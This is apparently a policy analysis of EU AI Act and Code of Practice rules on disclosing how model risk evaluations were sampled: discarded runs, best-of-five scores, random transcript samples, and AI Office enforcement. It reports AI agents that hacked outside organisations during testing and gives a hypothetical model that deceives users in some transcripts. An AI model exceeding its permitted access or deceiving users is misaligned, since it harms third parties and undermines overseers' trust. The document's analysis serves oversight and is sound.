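In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. So four of the eight companies whose elicitation the Future of Life Institute compared had signed the Safety and Security chapter.

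### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report on each new model. Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires the report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The signatory must also describe how it conducted and scored the evaluations, which tasks they contained and how it elicited the model's abilities. Where possible, it compares the scores with those of humans, other versions of the model and other evaluation settings.

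Measure 7.3(1)(f) also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must include any other transcript that materially changes how someone would understand a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample.

Appendix 3 sets the standard for the evaluations. Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that fairly indicate behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. Appendix 3.4 requires enough time, staff and computing, including computing for repeat runs, and suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

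The glossary contains most of what a statistician would look for. Its entry on internal validity mentions large enough samples, statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects a real effect), and repeated runs. But the entry introduces these with "e.g.", so they are only examples of how a developer might show validity. A developer could choose another of the examples, detailed inspection of transcripts, and leave out error bars. The example about repeated runs also specifies different conditions and environments, which doesn't describe five identical runs.

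| Item | Closest provision in the Safety and Security chapter | Expressly required? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Description of versions on the market; comparison of scores across versions | Mostly |
| Number of items | Description of the tests and tasks | No |
| Attempts per item | Description of scoring and elicitation | No |
| Number of runs | "All results" relevant to systemic risk | No |
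| Settings | Description of how the developer conducted the evaluation and elicited the model | Only in general terms |
| Aggregation | Description of scoring | Only in general terms |
| Selection rule | None for scores; the sample outputs must be random | No |
| Uncertainty | Significance and power, as examples of internal validity | No |

Appendix 3.2, the rule on elicitation, comes closest to requiring repeated attempts. It requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A hacker whose attack fails can usually try again. If a model breaks into a system on 2% of its attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A developer that made one attempt and reported failure would learn very little about this risk. Appendix 3.2 therefore gives developers a strong reason to make many attempts, though it doesn't require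 them to state the number.

The chapter doesn't cover most launch-day scores. Its named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A score in a mathematics competition is covered only if the developer uses it to assess one of these risks or another systemic risk it has identified. A company could therefore comply with the chapter and still advertise the best of five runs on a mathematics test.

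### When a developer wants a low score

A developer may benefit from reporting its lowest-scoring run on a risk test rather than its highest. Under the Code, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and a model that reaches a higher tier can require stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

Suppose a developer sets the boundary of its next tier at 20% on a test of hacking skills. The model's true average is 21%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run will fall below 20% about one time in four. With five runs, at least one will fall below 20% about 77% of the time. Reporting the lowest run would therefore usually keep the model in the lower tier, though it belongs in the higher one.

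The Code provides a partial safeguard by requiring signatories to add a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation. A margin of two or three points would prevent the mistake in this example. But the developer decides how large the margin should be, and will probably choose a smaller one if its results look more consistent than they are.

Low scores can also reduce a developer's obligations. If a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on all the benchmarks relevant to a risk, within a negligible margin of error, and meets some other conditions, the developer can treat it as similarly safe and doesn't have to bring in external evaluators for that risk. The developer must allow for measurement error in this comparison too, but the AI Office can check this only if it knows how many runs the scores are based on.

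### Does "all results" include discarded runs?

There is a good argument that Measure 7.3(1)(e) already covers discarded runs. A discarded run produces a result, and the measure requires all relevant results. The Model Report must also contain "any information relevant to understanding" the developer's risk analysis, including a list of items to which this measure belongs. The glossary defines "including" as setting a minimum, so the list does not limit the broader requirement. Knowing that a 19% score was the lowest of five is obviously relevant to understanding that score. Samwald and colleagues also tell signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

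A developer's lawyers could make a reasonable case for the opposite reading. The measure covers results relevant to understanding systemic risk, and the developer makes the first judgement about relevance, so it could decide that four more runs of the same test added nothing. The Code also allows "lighter-touch" evaluations during development that don't have to meet Appendix 3, and a developer might put unwanted runs in that category. The lawyers' strongest argument may be that the drafters gave exact numbers elsewhere, such as five samples and 20 business days, but wrote nothing about the number of runs.

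The duty to report attempts per item is easier to infer, because a developer has to describe how it scored an evaluation, and a proper description of a pass@12 score includes the number of attempts. The broader reading seems better for discarded runs that tested the released version. But a developer that left those runs out would have a respectable defence, and the Commission may not want to base one of its first fines on a disputed reading of a voluntary code.

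The AI Office could settle this without rewriting the Code by issuing guidance that "all results" includes every run started on the released version, finished or not. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance. The Office could also raise the matter in the taskforce of signatories it chairs, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. Signatories generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so the change could take effect fairly quickly.

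### What five samples show

Five transcripts can reveal some basic faults, such as a tool that never worked, but they are much less useful for finding behaviour that occurs only sometimes. If a share $q$ of all transcripts contains some behaviour, the chance that $n$ random samples all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose a model tries to deceive its user in 10% of transcripts. The chance that none of the five samples shows this is $0.9^5$, or 59%. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

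| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | Chance that five samples all miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Seeing the behaviour once doesn't show how common it is. If one of the five transcripts contains deception, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.5% to 72%.

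The requirement is somewhat better than this suggests, because it applies to each relevant evaluation. If a Model Report covers ten evaluations and the model deceives its user in 10% of the transcripts of each, the chance that none of the 50 samples shows deception is only 0.5%. Five samples per evaluation is therefore reasonable for finding behavior that a model shows everywhere, but poor for finding behavior that occurs in only one evaluation. If the developer has noticed an important rare event, it must report that transcript separately.

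A more serious weakness is that the developer draws the samples. The Code requires them to be random but doesn't explain how the developer should select them or prove that it did so fairly. A developer that dislikes the first five could draw again. If a behaviour appears in 10% of outputs, a random set of five will show no sign of it 59% of the time, but a developer that can choose between three sets will have at least one without it 93% of the time. This is the same as the best-of-five problem, but with examples instead of scores.

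It's also unclear which transcripts the developer should sample from. If it ran a test five times and reported one run, it might take all five samples from that run. The samples could be random and still include nothing from the other four runs.

The AI Office could fix both problems by first asking the developer for a numbered list of every transcript from every run, with the time and file hash of each. The AI Office would then choose numbers at random and ask for those transcripts. The developer couldn't redraw the sample, and editing a transcript would change its hash. The list would also show how many runs there had been. A dishonest developer could still leave a run off the list, but it would then be giving a regulator a false document.

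### What the AI Office gets and what the public gets

The AI Office receives far more than the public does.

| | Model Report (Measure 7.7) | Stored documentation (Measure 10.1) | Public summary (Measure 10.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | AI Office | AI Office, on request | Anyone |
| When | Normally by the day of release | For at least ten years after release | Only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
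| Evaluation results | All relevant results, with descriptions and samples | Detailed description, including results | High-level description |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | None listed | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

Anthropic could redact METR's assessment, but a signatory to the Code can't redact its Model Report to protect trade secrets, so the AI Office sees whatever details the report contains. Customers and rival researchers may never see those details, because the public version needs only a high-level account.

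The AI Office may also get the details late. If it considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the company can submit its full report, including evaluation results, scoring and sample transcripts, up to 15 business days after release. The company must still provide an interim report without delay, but this only has to explain why it thinks the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the overall risk landscape. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before anyone outside the company sees how the company sampled the outputs in its risk tests.

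The ten-year rule requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with results, but the Code doesn't expressly require them to keep every transcript. A company that deleted the logs of four unwanted runs could argue that it had kept everything required. Raw logs could be added to the list at little cost, and without them the AI Office might have nothing to check a developer's description against.

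### How the AI Office could pursue a hidden run

Suppose a Model Report gives 19% for the hacking test described earlier and states that the developer ran the test once, but the AI Office suspects there were other runs.

Enforcement would probably begin with a discussion between the AI Office and the developer. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it held with developers before August and plans to continue. These are less burdensome for everyone than a formal investigation, and they should be enough when the omission was an oversight.

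If the conversation didn't settle the matter, the AI Office could use Article 91 of the Act to demand a list of every run and the logs. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, and the developer then risks a fine for not answering. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The power to request information is probably the AI Office's most useful one over sampling. A developer that leaves four runs out of its Model Report can argue about what "all results" means, but it breaks the law if it responds to a formal request by falsely saying it started only one run.

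Under Article 92 the Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret so the developer can't prepare the next model for them.

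Repeating the test would show that the model averages about 21%, but the AI Office would still need the run logs to tell bad luck from selection. The two powers work better together, since a result that is hard to reproduce is a good reason to ask for the logs.

Article 93 lets the Commission require corrective measures, including restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. In urgent cases the Commission can provisionally block a model before opening formal proceedings, although an unreported run would hardly justify this unless it concealed a serious danger.

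A fine is the last step, after the Commission has sent the developer its preliminary findings and allowed at least 21 days for a written reply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and under the Act the higher figure applies. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That is far more than is needed to deter the developer in the earlier sales example, even with a 2% chance of discovery. The actual fine would have to be proportionate, so it could be much smaller.

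The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. An investigation restarts that period, and for a continuing breach the period begins only when the breach ends. Developers must keep their documentation for ten years, twice the basic period in which the Commission can fine them for breaches the documents reveal.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

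Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It sent no request to some leading developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

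None of these topics is sampling, though the question about external evaluators comes closest, since a developer that gives them little time or access limits how many runs they can do. Nothing public suggests that the AI Office has yet asked anyone for a list of runs, although it makes sense for a new regulator to begin with the theft of models.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office could presumably do the same if a company submitted an incomplete evaluation report.

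Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. The outcome could affect sampling disclosure, since under a broad exemption a developer might argue that the AI Office has no authority over its pre-release runs. That argument looks weak for a model the developer has since released, because Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model and the Model Report has to describe those evaluations. It is stronger for snapshots that the developer tested but never released.

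Mätzler's December 2 account mentions no penalty, so enforcement seems to have gone no further than the requests and investigations. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes an open letter that urged the Commission to use its powers early and to impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, thinks the first three to six months will probably shape enforcement for years. The Commission also faces political pressure against penalties. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

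### Who would notice?

Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* before the powers took effect. Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, and the AI Office has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

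This should be enough for spot checks. Ten reviews the size of METR's November assessment of Anthropic would occupy about six people for a year. The safety unit also has to read Model Reports, deal with incidents and follow up its requests, so it couldn't audit every evaluation of every model. It wouldn't need to, because if it picked one evaluation per developer at random each year and asked for all the run records, no company could be sure that a discarded run would stay hidden.

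The Commission could appoint outside experts, but the best qualified ones may have trouble showing they are independent. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous twelve months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have access agreements with developers, which don't automatically rule them out but could make them awkward choices. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations, so the AI Office is clearly interested in their way of working.

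The most promising source may be a developer's own employees, who know how many runs they launched. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers and a complaint tool for people and companies generally. A third channel serves businesses that build products on someone else's model. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, only the whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports. An engineer could use that tool to tell the AI Office which run numbers to ask for, and the developer would find it hard to give a false answer because it wouldn't know what the AI Office had already learned.

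Outsiders can still alert the AI Office to problems. Brando Benifei, a politician who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A hidden run is much harder to notice than a hack, so the AI Office can't rely on the news to learn of one.

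### Industry's objections

Companies objected to the Code as soon as it came out. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complained that it placed a disproportionate burden on developers.

The complaint about cost is partly justified for evaluations as a whole. A developer needs specialists in biology and hacking, weeks of testing, a large computing budget and outside evaluators, and must repeat some of this when the model changes. These costs could matter a lot for a small company. The Code makes some allowance by letting smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations.

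The objection about cost barely applies to sampling disclosure, which requires no extra runs. A company that has already paid for five runs can report all five for free.

The concern about confidentiality is more serious. Transcripts from a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and sending them to a regulator adds another place they could leak from. Developers might also worry that a competitor will see them, because a company facing a fine can get access to documents in the Commission's file.

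The rules address much of the concern about confidentiality. A signatory can submit its report through a secure channel, and EU law obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets. When another company gets access to the file, normally only named outside advisers, not its employees, can see the unredacted documents. An adviser who takes a job with that company or a competitor within three years must notify the Commission. The Commission can also withhold a document in exceptional cases.

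These protections can't remove the risk of a leak, so it would be reasonable for the AI Office to inspect the most dangerous transcripts on the developer's premises. But the risk is a reason to be careful with prompts and outputs, not to withhold the number of runs.

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is partly right, at least about sampling, because a careful company can't tell from the Code whether it has to report discarded runs. A clearer rule would fix this and also protect honest developers from being compared with competitors that report less.

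### California and New York

Two American state laws also cover severe risks from the most advanced models, but neither requires sampling details. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, but not the number of attempts, the settings or the discarded runs. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that reported only its lowest score on a weapons test might break the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a sampling rule, because it required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to replicate them. Governor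 Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.
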